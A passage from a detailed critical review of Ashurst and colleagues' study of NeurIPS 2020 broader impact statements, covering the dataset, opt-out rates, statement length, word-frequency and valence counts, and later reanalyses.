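# Ashurst et al.'s analysis of the NeurIPS 2020 broader impact statements

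## The 2020 requirement and the dataset built from it

*AI Ethics Statements* (2021), by Carolyn Ashurst, Emmie Hine, Paul Sedille and Alexis Carlier, is a study of how machine learning researchers described the effects of their own work on society. In 2020, the NeurIPS conference required every paper to include a broader impact statement on the ethical aspects of the research and its societal consequences, good and bad. Ashurst and colleagues collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. About one paper in ten effectively opted out. The average statement was 169 words long, and positive terms were more common than negative ones. Two-thirds of the papers had at least one author at a North American institution. Ashurst and colleagues presented a revised version of the study in June 2022 at FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing.

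### What NeurIPS asked for

NeurIPS, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, is an annual meeting run by a non-profit foundation. Machine learning researchers publish much of their best work at conferences, so a change to a large conference's submission rules affects much of the field. The 2020 meeting, the first held online, had 22,011 participants, up from 13,000 the year before (NeurIPS, 2020). Its general chair and four programme chairs wrote the submission rules. Three of the five worked at Google, Facebook and DeepMind, and the other two at universities, according to the conference's press release (NeurIPS, 2020).

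In its FAQ for authors, NeurIPS (2020) cited a 2018 proposal as motivation for the new requirement. In *It's Time to Do Something*, a reissue of that proposal, Hecht, Wilcox and colleagues (2021) complained that computing researchers advertise the benefits of their work and almost never mention its harms. They compared this to doctors who write about what a treatment cures and leave out the side effects. They wanted peer reviewers to use their gatekeeping power to insist that papers and grant proposals consider all reasonable impacts, positive and negative, and support them with citations. A paper could do this in a "Broader Impacts" section near the end, for example. As a first test of what counted as reasonable, they suggested that authors address any relevant harm that had already drawn significant media coverage.

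Hecht and colleagues anticipated the objection that researchers cannot foresee every use of a technology. They replied that researchers already make predictions whenever they promise benefits, and that many harms, such as job losses from driverless vehicles, were obvious years ahead. They expected some authors to paste in boilerplate, but thought even that would be better than saying nothing. They argued that conferences should still publish a paper likely to do more harm than good, but that the field should count the choice of such projects against a researcher in hiring and promotion, as it does plagiarism.

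The NeurIPS *Call For Papers* (2020) required authors to include "a statement of the potential broader impact of their work", covering its ethical aspects and future societal consequences, and to "take care to discuss both positive and negative outcomes". The statement did not count towards the eight-page limit. Under a separate clause, NeurIPS could reject a paper on ethical grounds whatever its scientific quality, for instance if its methods, applications or data reinforced unfair bias or had harm as their primary purpose. In a forum post of 24 February, *The recent NeurIPS call for papers requires authors to include a statement*, Ofer (2020) noted that neither clause had appeared in earlier years. One reader replied that without guidance on how to analyse societal effects, people would "think of wildly different things".

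The section was mandatory, but NeurIPS told authors they could write that a discussion was "not applicable" if their work was very theoretical, or general enough that they foresaw no particular application. It suggested the wording "This work does not present any foreseeable societal consequence". Much of machine learning consists of general methods, so the exemption could cover many papers. It also fit poorly with another line in the call for papers, which said that algorithmic papers should at least illustrate how the algorithm might end up in an application.

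Enforcement was just as ambiguous. NeurIPS promised not to reject any paper solely because of its statement. Its *Reviewer Guidelines* (2020) had reviewers mark whether the authors had adequately addressed broader impact ("yes", "no" or "only partially"), but attached no consequence to the answer. In the next question, reviewers could flag the paper as raising an ethical concern, but they were told to keep their rating independent of the flag. The two rules were compatible on paper, since a submission could be rejected over the research itself but not solely over a poor statement. Still, an author's safest course was probably to say little, because a thin statement carried no formal penalty and a frank account of possible misuse might give a reviewer grounds for a flag.

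### The ethics review

Flagged papers went through a separate ethics review. Michael Littman, speaking for the conference, told VentureBeat that ordinary reviewers would judge only technical merit, and that a flagged paper would also need a positive assessment from reviewers with expertise in ethics (*NeurIPS requires AI researchers to account for societal impact and financial conflicts*, 2020). The programme chairs later wrote that they had appointed an ethics adviser and 22 ethics reviewers, who assessed only the 13 papers that had both a flag and strong technical reviews (quoted on the blog Computational Complexity in *The Ethics Board*, 2021). The chairs rejected four of these papers and accepted seven on conditions. Some of the seven needed a thorough rewrite of the broader impact section, with a clearer discussion of risks and mitigations. Others needed changes to the research itself,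 such as the removal of a problematic dataset.

Yuan (2020), in *Google, Stanford, & MIT Top NeurIPS 2020 Accepted Papers List*, reported that 8,186 papers went to reviewers. The ethics reviewers saw only thirteen, or about one in 630. That ratio is a poor guide to how often reviewers had concerns, because a flagged paper with weak technical reviews never reached the ethics reviewers. It is also unclear what separated the four rejected papers from the seven that survived. The writer at Computational Complexity could not tell what criteria the chairs had applied, and warned of "a fine line" between enforcing professional ethics and rejecting papers for asking unwelcome questions.

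Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021), in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*, compared the NeurIPS requirement with older kinds of oversight. Institutional review boards, which approve research on human subjects, look at direct effects on those subjects before the work begins. Research funders also ask early, and about wider effects, but word their questions so that applicants mostly describe benefits. NeurIPS asked about wider effects, both good and bad, but only after the research was finished, which left little room to change it. When a British research council had earlier asked nanoscience applicants to list the risks of their projects, most wrote about minor matters such as laboratory safety, and none discussed future effects on society. In later interviews, the applicants said they had lacked guidance and felt out of their depth.

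### Building the dataset

The conference produced the raw material, and Ashurst and colleagues turned it into something countable:

1. They downloaded the PDF of every paper on the NeurIPS 2020 proceedings website. The site listed 1,899 papers in November 2020. It later took one down, and the team dropped it too, which left 1,898.
2. They converted the PDFs to XML, a format that marks up the parts of a document, and extracted each paper's title and impact statement.
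3. They added subject areas. Authors had picked a primary and a secondary area when they submitted, and the programme chairs passed these on. The 162 detailed primary areas fall into ten broad categories.
4. They scraped author names from the proceedings and took affiliations from a separate scrape.
5. They tagged each affiliation with a location and as either industry or academia.

The team published the dataset, the code and a simple tool for browsing the results, so others can rerun the counts or analyze the text in other ways. In a privacy note added to the 2022 version, they wrote that they expected no significant consequences for named researchers, partly because the length of a statement does not "reveal anything about content or quality". This is hard to reconcile with the study's use of length to measure engagement, meaning how seriously authors took the task.

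The main limitation of the dataset is that it contains only the final versions of accepted papers. It lacks the statements from about 7,500 of the 9,467 full submissions, so it cannot show whether rejected papers had worse statements or whether a good statement helped a paper get accepted. Accepted authors could also revise their statements after the reviews, and the ethics review required some of them to. A published statement may therefore reflect what an author thought in June 2020 or what the author wrote in October after a reviewer complained. The dataset cannot distinguish the two because it has no first drafts and no record of how reviewers judged each statement.

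### Who is represented

Academic affiliations alone appeared on 1,163 papers (61%), industry affiliations alone on 122 (6%) and both on 613 (32%). Almost two in five papers therefore had at least one author with an industry affiliation. Google appeared on 240 papers (13%). Since only 122 papers came from industry alone, at least 118 of the Google papers must also have had an academic affiliation. Google, Stanford, Microsoft, MIT and UC Berkeley together appeared on over 28% of papers. Alphabet, the parent company of Google and DeepMind, appeared on over 16%.

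The papers were even more concentrated by region, with North American institutions appearing on 67% of them and European ones on 29%. The study gives 27% for Asia, but its count of 551 papers out of 1,898 is 29%, the same as Europe. This error appears in both versions of the study and makes no substantive difference. Oceania had 58 papers, South America 10 and Africa three. By country, the United States appeared on 1,229 papers, followed by China with 295 and the United Kingdom with 222.

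Sergey Ivanov, a researcher at the advertising technology company Criteo, independently analysed the list of accepted papers in autumn 2020. His count, which Yuan reported, is a rough check on these figures.

| Affiliation | Papers, Ashurst and colleagues | Papers, Ivanov (reported by Yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 240 | 169 |
| Stanford | 141 | 104 |
| MIT | 92 | 98 |
| United States | 1,229 | 1,178 |
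| China | 295 | 259 |
| United Kingdom | 222 | 195 |

The two counts agree on the broad picture and on the order of the countries, but they differ considerably on Google, whose share would fall from 13% to about 9% on Ivanov's figures. A looser rule for matching names could explain why Ashurst and colleagues found more papers for Google and Stanford, but not why they found fewer for MIT. The concentration is well supported, though any one institution's exact share depends on how the researcher cleans the affiliation data.

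Ashurst and colleagues present these numbers as a guide to whose voices the statements represent, but the guide is indirect. The data are counted by paper, so one Google employee among ten authors makes it a Google paper, and the data don't show which of the ten wrote the statement. Location refers to the institution, not to where a researcher comes from. Affiliation is an even weaker guide to a researcher's outlook. Ashurst and colleagues suggest that any institutional bias at the most prolific organisations would have a large effect, and that company incentives may reach academics through joint papers. In the 2021 version they wrote that many academics "are likely to be affected" by such incentives. By 2022 they had softened this to "might be affected", which is closer to what a count of affiliations can support.

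A paper's subject also matters because the requirement had a "not applicable" option. Algorithms was the largest category, with 504 papers, and Ashurst et al. place it with Theory (195) and Optimization (125) towards the theoretical end of the field. These three categories make up 43% of the conference's papers. Only 77 papers, or 4%, had the social aspects of machine learning as their primary subject.

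### The authors' own part in it

Ashurst had been involved in the requirement from early on. With Anderljung and colleagues, she was first author of *A Guide to Writing the NeurIPS Impact Statement*, an unofficial guide for researchers who had to write one. The Centre for the Governance of AI published the guide, and NeurIPS linked to guidance from the Centre in its own advice to authors. Ashurst was also one of five organisers of *Navigating the Broader Impacts of AI Research* (2020), a workshop at the conference that December. The organisers invited analyses of the statement's strengths and limitations, and the workshop site (NeurIPS, 2020) mentioned the concern that AI researchers were badly placed to reason about the effects of their work. The next year's chairs drew on views from the workshop when they replaced the mandatory statement with a paper checklist of questions on responsible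 research.

Because of this history, the team knew the rule well and Ashurst had some stake in the idea behind it. Anyone can check the counts, but one of the interpretations needs more care. Ashurst and colleagues write that outside guidance gave researchers "some additional help", and cite Ashurst's guide as an example. They do not measure how many authors read it or whether those who did wrote better statements.

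## How many authors opted out and how much the rest wrote

Ashurst and colleagues measured engagement in two ways. They counted the authors who declined the task, and they counted the words in every statement.

### Opt-outs

The team treated any statement of more than 60 words as an attempt and labelled the other 361, 19% of the total, by hand. They judged 185 of these to be opt-outs, or 10% of all papers, and the remaining 176 to be attempts.

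Many short statements were hard to classify. Some authors implied that the task did not apply to them but then mentioned real-world uses or described at length what the work would do for their own field. One group foresaw no ethical issues that were not "well understood by now". Another wrote that its method "brings risk" without elaborating. The team marked 74 statements as ambiguous and counted 45 of them as opt-outs. If none of the 74 were really opt-outs, the total would fall to 140 papers (7%), and if all of them were, it would rise to 214 (11%). "About one in ten" is therefore a fair summary, even though almost a quarter of the opt-outs were judgement calls. The paper does not report how often two readers agreed on a label.

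The 60-word cut-off is a bigger weakness because it can only undercount opt-outs. An author who took 80 words to explain that a theorem has no foreseeable consequences counts as having made an attempt. The team did not label the 1,537 longer statements by hand, so the true opt-out rate could be above 11%.

Opt-outs varied far more by subject than by anything else:

| Primary subject | Papers | Opt-out rate | Mean length (words) |
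|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | 195 | 25% | 117 |
| Optimization | 125 | 24% | 118 |
| Applications | 283 | 2% | 203 |
| Social aspects of machine learning | 77 | 1% | 211 |

In the social aspects category, 1% is a single paper. Theory and Optimization made up 17% of the conference but about 43% of the opt-outs, which is roughly what you would expect given the exemption for theoretical work. Ashurst and colleagues note that 75% of Theory papers still opted in. This suggests some willingness to take part, although a paper needed to do very little to count as opting in.

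Opt-out rates differed little by affiliation. They were 11% for academic papers, 9% for mixed papers and 7% for industry papers. The industry figure comes from only eight opt-outs among 122 papers, and four more would have raised it to the average. The rates by region were 9% for North America, 11% for Asia and 12% for Europe.

### Length

The mean statement was 169 words long, or about seven sentences. The median was lower, at 138 words, because a few statements were very long. Excluding the opt-outs raises the mean to 184 words, which implies that the opt-outs averaged roughly 30. The shortest statements were just "Not applicable", and the longest had 4,337 words and 150 sentences.

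NeurIPS may have influenced how much authors wrote. Its FAQ pointed them to an example paper with a 191-word ethics statement, so those who wrote a single paragraph may have been following the example rather than trying to save effort.

Within the Applications category, statements in health papers averaged 265 words and those in computational biology papers 255, though each group had only 12 papers. The largest contrast was between the 35 papers on natural language processing, which averaged 340 words, and the 96 on computer vision, which averaged 166. Two-thirds of that gap comes from the 4,337-word statement, which belonged to a language paper. Ashurst and colleagues note that without it, the language average drops to 223 words.

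The same paper inflates the Applications average in the table. Without it, that average would fall from 203 words to about 188, while the average for the whole conference would fall by only about two words. Medians by subject would have avoided the problem, but Ashurst et al. give only means.

### The GPT-3 statement

The longest statement came from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's language model GPT-3. The statement covered the benefits in one sentence, listing uses such as code completion and better search engines, and devoted almost all the rest to harms. Brown, Mann and colleagues explained that they wanted to stimulate work on mitigation and did not necessarily think the harms were greater than the benefits.

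They listed misuses that a text generator could make easier, including phishing, spam and fraudulent essay writing, and then considered who might attempt them. They monitored forums where people discuss malware and misinformation, and found significant discussion of misuse after OpenAI released GPT-2, the previous model, in 2019, but no successful deployments since. State-backed groups rarely discuss their operations openly, so the team consulted professional threat analysts about them.

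The section also included experiments on bias, in which the team gave GPT-3 openings such as "The detective was a" for 388 occupations. For 83% of them, the model was more likely to continue with a male word than a female one. The team then generated text about racial groups and scored the sentiment of the words that appeared disproportionately with each. "Black" had the lowest score in five of the seven models tested. Words such as "terrorism" appeared more often with Islam than with other religions. In a shorter passage on energy, the team estimated that generating 100 pages of text could take about 0.4 kilowatt-hours.

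Few other papers could have drawn on so many people for this work. The list of contributions credits Sandhini Agarwal with the fairness analysis and Ariel Herbert-Voss with the threat analysis. Gretchen Krueger edited and stress-tested the policy sections, and Jack Clark led the overall analysis of ethical impacts.

On NeurIPS's review page for *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), all four reviewers praised the section. One wrote that it could have made a great NeurIPS paper by itself. Another wanted more of the ethics discussion in the main body and some of the experimental results moved to the appendix to make room.

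Ashurst and colleagues cite the statement as evidence that the requirement can promote reflection, and the credits as a sign of collaboration. The paper is weak evidence for either effect. OpenAI's interest in misuse seems to date from GPT-2, before NeurIPS announced the requirement in February 2020, and one reviewer read the section as a response to criticism of the earlier version of the work. OpenAI might well have done the same analysis without the requirement, although the exemption from the page limit gave it space to report the results.

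### The United States and China

Impact statements averaged 182 words in the 795 papers whose authors all had US affiliations, and 135 words in 97 papers with Chinese affiliations. Those 97 are presumably the papers with only Chinese affiliations, because 295 papers had at least one.

Ashurst et al. offer several possible explanations. Researchers in China and the US may hold different attitudes to ethics and to machine learning's social effects. In China, the government has taken the lead on AI ethics, while large American companies have tended to write their own codes. Longer statements from US companies could reflect those efforts, whether sincere or for show. Language may also matter, since NeurIPS papers must be in English and a discursive section is harder to write in a second language.

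The company explanation does not fit the comparison well. The 795 papers include both university and company work, and the study does not separate the two within the United States. Across the whole conference, length differed little by affiliation type. The language explanation is more plausible, though the study does not test it. Opt-outs probably contribute little to the gap, since the rates for Asia and North America were only two percentage points apart. Most of the difference must then come from how much people wrote when they did not opt out, which fluency would affect.

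The comparison also does not control for subject area. If Chinese institutions contributed relatively more theory or computer vision papers, their average would be lower whatever their authors thought about ethics. But subject mix is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Theory and Applications papers differ by 86 words on average, so for those two subjects alone to produce a gap of 47 words, the countries' shares of each would have to differ by more than 50 percentage points. The GPT-3 paper probably also belongs to the US group, and without it the US average would be about 177 words. A gap of about 40 words would remain, and there is no good way to choose between the explanations for it.

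### Whether length measures engagement

These comparisons matter only if longer statements reflect more serious thought. Ashurst and colleagues include a disclaimer about length in their privacy note, but in their discussion they list the variation in length and the shortness of the average statement under "Quality deficits". They add that one might take the many very short statements as evidence that authors trivialised the effects of their work.

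In the study's defense, the disclaimer concerned named individuals, and a measure too noisy to judge one person can still be informative about a thousand. But averages are useful only if length and quality are related to some degree, which Ashurst et al. never check. A very short statement can't contain a detailed analysis, since nobody can examine misuse, bias and mitigation in 20 words, but a long one may contain only generalities.

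Word counts can miss changes in what authors write, as a later study of a similar requirement shows. Since late 2022, ACL and EMNLP, two leading conferences on language processing, have required papers to include a section on their limitations. In *What Limits Us?*, Thaeprasit, Kehasukcharoen and colleagues (2026) analysed 16,067 of these sections from 2020 to 2025. They used a language model to label each type of limitation and checked its labels against human ones on a sample. At EMNLP, the median section was 138 words long in 2022 and 139 in 2025, but the average number of distinct limitations per section rose by about a fifth, from 2.49 to 3.02.

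The average number of topics rose at EMNLP, but at ACL it was 2.89 in both 2023 and 2025, and it does not measure quality. Thaeprasit and colleagues also found 90 papers in 2025 whose limitations sections did not formally acknowledge any limitation. The ones they reviewed by hand contained only proposals for future work. These papers would still be counted as complying if one only counted sections. The median length at EMNLP in 2022, the first conference under the new rule, was the same as at NeurIPS in 2020. That may be a coincidence, but it could also mean that researchers write about a paragraph when a conference demands an extra section, whatever the subject.

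Another way to gauge effort is to ask the authors. For *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time*, Abuhamad and Rheault (2020), who both worked at the Montreal company Element AI, ran an anonymous online survey and recruited through email lists, Slack and social media. They received 50 responses, 37 of them from people who had submitted a paper to NeurIPS. The great majority of these submitters had spent less than two hours on the statement, and almost half had not found it challenging. More than three-quarters believed the statements had played no part in the decision on their paper. Almost 90% thought it unclear how reviewers would assess a statement, but 43% were confident theirs met the requirement.

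Some respondents were openly dismissive. One wrote, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels." Others felt unqualified to judge the effects of their work, or thought theoretical research was too far from any application for them to do more than speculate. Some supporters of the requirement valued the thinking it forced them to do. Respondents rejected "broader impact" as the right way to frame the task by 56% to 44%. When Abuhamad and Rheault asked what would have helped most, 92% said examples of statements.

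Ashurst and colleagues use this survey to argue that authors spent little time on their statements. They also report that 16% of respondents, about six people, sought outside support, which they treat as a possible sign of collaboration across disciplines. Abuhamad and Rheault found that 83.8% of submitters had written the statement with their co-authors alone, and described the rest as taking various approaches, such as accepting support or seeking it. Six volunteers from an online survey are very weak evidence of how common outside help was across 9,467 submissions.

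The time figures are more useful, but they do not show that length is a good measure. The survey did not match hours to word counts, so it cannot show that the quickest authors wrote the shortest statements. Two hours is also plenty of time to write 169 words. Participation was voluntary, so the survey may have attracted people with strong views on either side.

The programme chairs reported that about 9% of submissions had no broader impact section, and that most of the rest had sections of about 100 words. In accepted papers, the median section was 138 words. The difference may be because authors added text before publication, or because those who wrote more also wrote stronger papers.

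The 9% of submissions that left the section out also count as opting out, because their authors declined the task just as those who wrote "not applicable" did. If the remaining submissions had opted out at the same 10% rate as the accepted papers, the combined share would be about 18%. This estimate is rough because some authors who first omitted the section may have added a "not applicable" before publication. Still, the opt-out rate among published papers probably understates how many people who submitted to NeurIPS in 2020 declined to discuss the effects of their work.

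## What the statements discussed and how they were framed

### The most common words

To find out what authors wrote about, Ashurst and colleagues counted the words in all 1,898 statements, leaving out common ones such as "the" and "and". The most frequent words were mostly technical. "Learning" came first with 2,516 occurrences, followed by "work", "data", "models" and "applications". The team therefore made a second list of the 30 most frequent words that they judged to be related to society.

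Ashurst et al. concluded from word counts that privacy, fairness, robustness and safety were common topics. "Privacy" occurred 403 times, "biases" 334, "robust" 309, "bias" 307, "fairness" 243 and "safety" 202. They wrote that the themes were fairly consistent across locations and types of affiliation, but gave no breakdown. They had also planned to compare subject areas, but reported no result for that comparison.

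The words "impact", "impacts", "societal", "future", "consequences", "ethical" and "broader" all come from the wording of the requirement, and together they make up almost a third of the occurrences on the list. Ashurst and colleagues also noticed that some authors had closely followed four bullet points in the official template.

The ranking of concerns depends on whether related words are counted together. "Privacy" was the most frequent single word for a specific concern, but "bias", "biases" and "fairness" together occurred 884 times, more than twice as often. "Robust", "robustness" and "adversarial" together occurred 865 times.

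These are counts of occurrences, so the share of papers that mention a topic could be quite different. The 403 uses of "privacy" could come from 403 statements (21% of the total) or from far fewer that repeated the word. Longer statements also contribute more to the counts. The GPT-3 statement has as many words as 26 average ones, and much of it is about bias.

Several of the words also have technical meanings, and a count includes those uses among the social concerns. In statistics, bias is a systematic error in an estimate, and a robust method still works when the data are noisy. "Adversarial" can refer to an attack on a system, but it also appears in the name of a popular type of image generator, the generative adversarial network.

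Stanford HCI's *AI Broader Impact Statements*, a demonstration page for a text-analysis tool, reprints ten of the statements in full, and two of them show the problem. One describes algorithms with "provable robustness guarantees" against noisy data and says they could reduce unfairness when the data about some demographic groups are noisier than the rest. "Robustness" is a technical term here, but it would count as a social theme. The statement makes its social point with the word "unfairness", which a whole-word search for "fairness" would miss. The other statement warns that people with bad intentions could use a method to find samples closely tied to private attributes. That is a privacy risk, but the statement never uses the word "privacy".

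Ashurst and colleagues also listed words for areas of application. "Medical" occurred 238 times, "healthcare" 104 and "health" 96, compared with 79 for "surveillance". The statements of the 12 health papers contained only about 3,200 words in total, so very few of the mentions of medicine can come from them. Authors in other areas seem to have used medicine as an example of what a general method might be good for.

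### A closer reading of 300 statements

Ashurst and colleagues wanted only a flavour of the topics, and referred readers elsewhere for a thorough treatment. That treatment came from Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021), in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*. They took a sample of 300 of the statements and carried out a thematic analysis, a method in which researchers read each text, label what they find and group the labels into themes. Their themes fell into three groups:

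- how authors expressed consequences, including whether these were positive or negative, how specific they were and how certain the authors sounded
- which areas of life or research the consequences affected
- what authors recommended for reducing harm

The table sets the shares of six themes beside the word counts.

| Theme | Share of 300 statements (Nanayakkara and colleagues) | Occurrences in all 1,898 statements (Ashurst and colleagues) |
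|---|---|---|
| Bias | 24% | 884 ("biases", "bias", "fairness") |
| Robustness and reliability | 21% | 865 ("robust", "adversarial", "robustness") |
| Privacy | 19% | 403 ("privacy") |
| Environment | 10% | Not on the list |
| Interpretability | 10% | Not on the list |
| Labour | 6% | Not on the list |

The two methods put bias, robustness and privacy in the same order once related words are added together, but the gaps between them differ. Bias words appeared more than twice as often as "privacy", but only about a quarter more statements discussed bias than privacy. Repetition, technical uses of "bias" and privacy concerns expressed in other words could all contribute to the difference. Nanayakkara and colleagues could separate the technical and societal senses of "bias" because they read the sentences.

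If the 300 statements are a random sample, each share has a margin of error of up to about five percentage points, so bias and robustness could be in the opposite order in the full set of statements. The gap between these two themes and labour is too large to be due to sampling error.

Ashurst and colleagues do not include efficiency among the topics they highlight, although it is one of the areas of impact in the close reading by Nanayakkara and colleagues. They mention efficiency when they introduce that study, but omit it when they list the study's themes as matching their own. It is also missing from their word list, either because "efficiency" and "efficient" each occurred fewer than 202 times or because the team considered them technical.

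Leaving out efficiency makes the topics read like a list of worries: bias, privacy, robustness and safety. Authors usually present efficiency as a benefit. In one reprinted statement, for instance, they promise to reduce the time, energy and expense of training models. There is a case for the omission, since Ashurst and colleagues were interested in which issues the field recognised, and faster training is not an ethical issue in the way that privacy is.

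The close reading is also more useful for finding neglected topics than a list of the 30 most frequent words, which can't show what is rare. Only about 18 of the 300 statements discussed labour, although Hecht and colleagues had cited job losses as a harm researchers could foresee.

### Counting positive and negative words

Ashurst and colleagues also examined whether the statements presented consequences as positive or negative (their valence). They used WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning, to build a list of synonyms for "positive". They then counted how often these words occurred in each statement, ignoring negated uses. They repeated this for "negative", "strength" and "limitation".

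| Synonyms of | Positive | Negative | Strength | Limitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of statements with at least one | 90% | 80% | 60% | 37% |
| Average number per statement | 4.6 | 3.6 | 1.3 | 0.6 |

Positive words were about 28% more common than negative ones, and words for strength were more than twice as common as words for limitation. The percentages show the same pattern and are more reliable because each statement counts once, however long it is.

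The paper does not print its lists of synonyms, but the totals suggest they were very broad. The statements averaged 4.6 positive words each, or about 8,700 in total, while "societal", the 30th most common word, occurred only 497 times. To reach 8,700, the positive list would need at least 18 words nearly as common as "societal", unless it included some of the 30 most common words or everyday words such as "well".

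The direct synonyms of "positive" are unlikely to account for that total. WordNet's entry for *positive* links its main sense to "affirmative", "constructive", "optimistic" and "supportive". Other senses, reproduced in wordfinder.cafe's *plus, positive*, add "confident", "convinced", "irrefutable" and "electropositive". The team probably went on to follow WordNet's links from these words to others, and each step would add more words with little connection to benefits.

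Ashurst and colleagues call the counts "a crude proxy" and note, for example, that an author who mentions a use in healthcare may well mean it as a benefit without using a positive word. "Our method could help radiologists find tumours" would score zero. The counts can also miss harms, since a sentence like "Police could use this to identify protesters" contains no obviously negative word.

Technical terms cause the opposite error. The sentence "We minimise the negative log-likelihood over positive definite matrices" is purely mathematical, but would add one to both the positive and negative counts. Ordinary words can also be misclassified. WordNet lists "overconfident" as a synonym of "positive", in the sense of being too sure of oneself. If the team's list included it, a warning that doctors might become overconfident in a system's predictions would count as positive.

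Authors often use negative words to describe a problem their work would solve, rather than a harm it might cause. One of the reprinted statements, about a way of training neural networks, uses the words "dangerous" and "catastrophic" in the part about benefits. "Dangerous" refers to using methods that nobody understands, and "catastrophic" to wrong predictions in healthcare and driving, which the authors hope their work will make less likely. Another statement describes labelling medical scans by hand as slow and inconsistent in order to promote an automatic method.

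If this habit is common, the count of negative words overstates how much authors wrote about harm, and the statements favoured benefits by more than 4.6 to 3.6. But if WordNet offered more synonyms, or more common ones, for "positive" than for "negative", the positive count would be higher even in a balanced statement. Ashurst and colleagues also had no baseline, such as counts from the papers' introductions, to show whether the impact statements were unusually positive or typical of how researchers write.

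### Patterns that a count cannot see

Evidence beyond the word counts also supports the conclusion that authors favoured benefits. Nanayakkara and colleagues found that some statements left out negative consequences, some denied there were any, and some covered them only briefly. Others discussed only the consequences for the authors' own technical field. The ten statements reprinted by Stanford HCI include examples of most of these patterns.

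The statement about training neural networks has 14 sentences on background and benefits and ends with three on risk. In those three, the authors concede that their approach could introduce unwanted bias and so cause problems of "fairness and privacy", but they don't explain who might be affected or how.

The impact statement for a paper on learned optimizers, which are programs that learn how to train other models, includes the claim that, as a fundamental technique, "it seems to pose no substantial societal risk". The rest describes the technique's advantages. A word count that didn't connect "no" with "risk" could record this denial as attention to harm.

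**Technical consequences only.** A statement about quantum machine learning gives as benefits that the algorithm is exponentially faster and works under weaker assumptions, and as a drawback that near-term quantum computers can't run it. The word "drawback" would probably add to the negative count, although the statement doesn't describe any effects on people outside the field.

Some statements mention only benefits. The statement for a paper on matching the shapes of three-dimensional objects describes the work as useful for product design, which it calls labour-intensive. The medical imaging statement says the work will save the hours that experts spend labelling scans. Neither discusses how this would affect the people who do these jobs now.

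Only three of the ten statements on the demonstration page describe a harm to people that the research itself might cause, whereas 80% of all statements contained a negative word. Ten examples are too few to estimate a rate, but they show that a statement can contain many negative words without answering the question NeurIPS asked.

In one paper on image editing, more than half of the statement was about the risk that people would pass off generated images as real photographs. The researchers ran an existing detector on their own images and found that it caught over 90% of them on average. They warned that compression or deliberate attacks could make detection harder, and that technical fixes would not be enough without public awareness and regulation.

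Authors also differed in how they limited the effects they considered. Ashurst and colleagues cite one paper that considered only immediate effects, such as those within six months, and another that considered only whether its effects were new. With either limit, an author could truthfully report no harm without addressing later or familiar harms.

### A reanalysis with a language model

Reading 300 statements takes a lot of work, and reading 1,898 would take far more. *Concept Induction* (2024) introduced LLooM, a tool that uses a language model to do much of this work. The model extracts quotations from each text, condenses them into short points and groups similar points. It then names the idea each group shares and writes a yes-or-no question to check for that idea, such as whether a text discusses the risk of job losses from automation. Finally, the model answers each question for every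 text.

LLooM's developers tried it on the sample that Nanayakkara and colleagues had read, not on Ashurst and colleagues' full dataset. They generated concepts from at most 200 statements to keep the process fast. For comparison, they ran a standard topic model, which groups similar texts and describes each group with keywords.

The topic model found only two topics, one with the keywords "societal, consequences, foreseeable" and the other with "learning, work, data". It assigned 93% of the statements to the second. The keywords were mostly the same words that ranked highest in the frequency counts. LLooM found 14 concepts, including "Privacy Concerns", "Energy Conservation" and "Adversarial Attacks and Defenses", but could not match 9% of the statements to any of them. The concepts included benefits, harms and proposed remedies, such as checking data and systems.

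One concept was paired with the question of whether a statement discusses "potential benefits and risks". This question is much closer to what Ashurst and colleagues wanted to measure than a count of synonyms is, and a researcher could apply it to all 1,898 statements. A model applying it would also have to recognise whether a risk came from the research or from the problem the research was meant to solve.

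The labels would need checking first. LLooM's developers tested four of the concepts from the NeurIPS statements against the judgement of one human reader. The tool's labels matched the reader's 90% of the time, but that figure includes the easy cases in which a concept plainly did not apply. When LLooM labelled a statement as matching a concept, the reader agreed only 61% of the time. Some of the mismatches are probably legitimate disagreement, since many of the tool's apparent mistakes were plausible readings of borderline texts. Language models have improved a great deal since 2024, so a repeat would probably do better.

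## The three lessons and how they have held up

Ashurst and colleagues draw three lessons for research communities that govern themselves. Authors need an incentive to do the task well, they need to know what the conference expects, and the process needs transparency and open debate. Conferences have changed their rules several times since 2020, so each lesson can be checked against later evidence.

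### The framework behind the lessons

The study takes its framework from a paper by Prunkl and colleagues, including Ashurst, that listed four benefits and six harms an impact requirement might bring. Ashurst and colleagues claim to have evidence for four of these ten effects.

| Possible effect | Meaning | Evidence claimed? |
|---|---|---|
| Anticipation | Researchers spot uses and risks earlier | No |
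| Action | Researchers, companies or policymakers respond to those risks | No |
| Reflection and awareness | Authors and readers think about the effects of research | Yes |
| Coordination | Statements show where the field agrees, and prompt work with other disciplines | Yes |
| Quality deficits | Statements are uninformative, biased, misleading or speculative | Yes |
| Trivialisation | Researchers come to think a short statement can settle a complex question | Yes |
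| Negative attitudes | Researchers resent the task, or responsible research in general | No |
| False sense of security | Statements overstate benefits or leave out risks, and people relax | No |
| Unintended signalling | Ethics looks like an afterthought, or like a job for individual researchers alone | No |
| Polarisation | The field splits along political or institutional lines | No |

The evidence for quality deficits is fairly strong, since many statements were short and some mentioned no harms. The evidence for trivialisation is weaker. Ashurst and colleagues infer it from the number of very short statements, but an author who writes "not applicable" may think that nobody could predict the effects of a theorem, rather than that a paragraph can settle the question. The evidence for coordination is mainly that the statements share common themes, but researchers can mention the same theme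 without agreeing about it.

The main argument for reflection is that 90% of all papers and 75% of Theory papers did not opt out. But the section was mandatory, so the high rate mostly shows that authors follow submission rules. The Theory figure is more informative because many of those authors were free to decline, but even for them a short paragraph was an easy way to avoid a reviewer's complaint. A better test is how many authors discuss societal effects when they don't have to.

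### Incentives

Ashurst and colleagues argue that the 2020 process "incentivised minimal engagement". Authors had to write something, but NeurIPS set no quality standard and did not reward good statements. Statements didn't count toward the page limit, but writing a careful one still took time that authors could spend on the paper itself. Prunkl and colleagues had suggested remedies that included awarding prizes for good statements, encouraging people to cite them, and making an unsatisfactory statement grounds for rejection.

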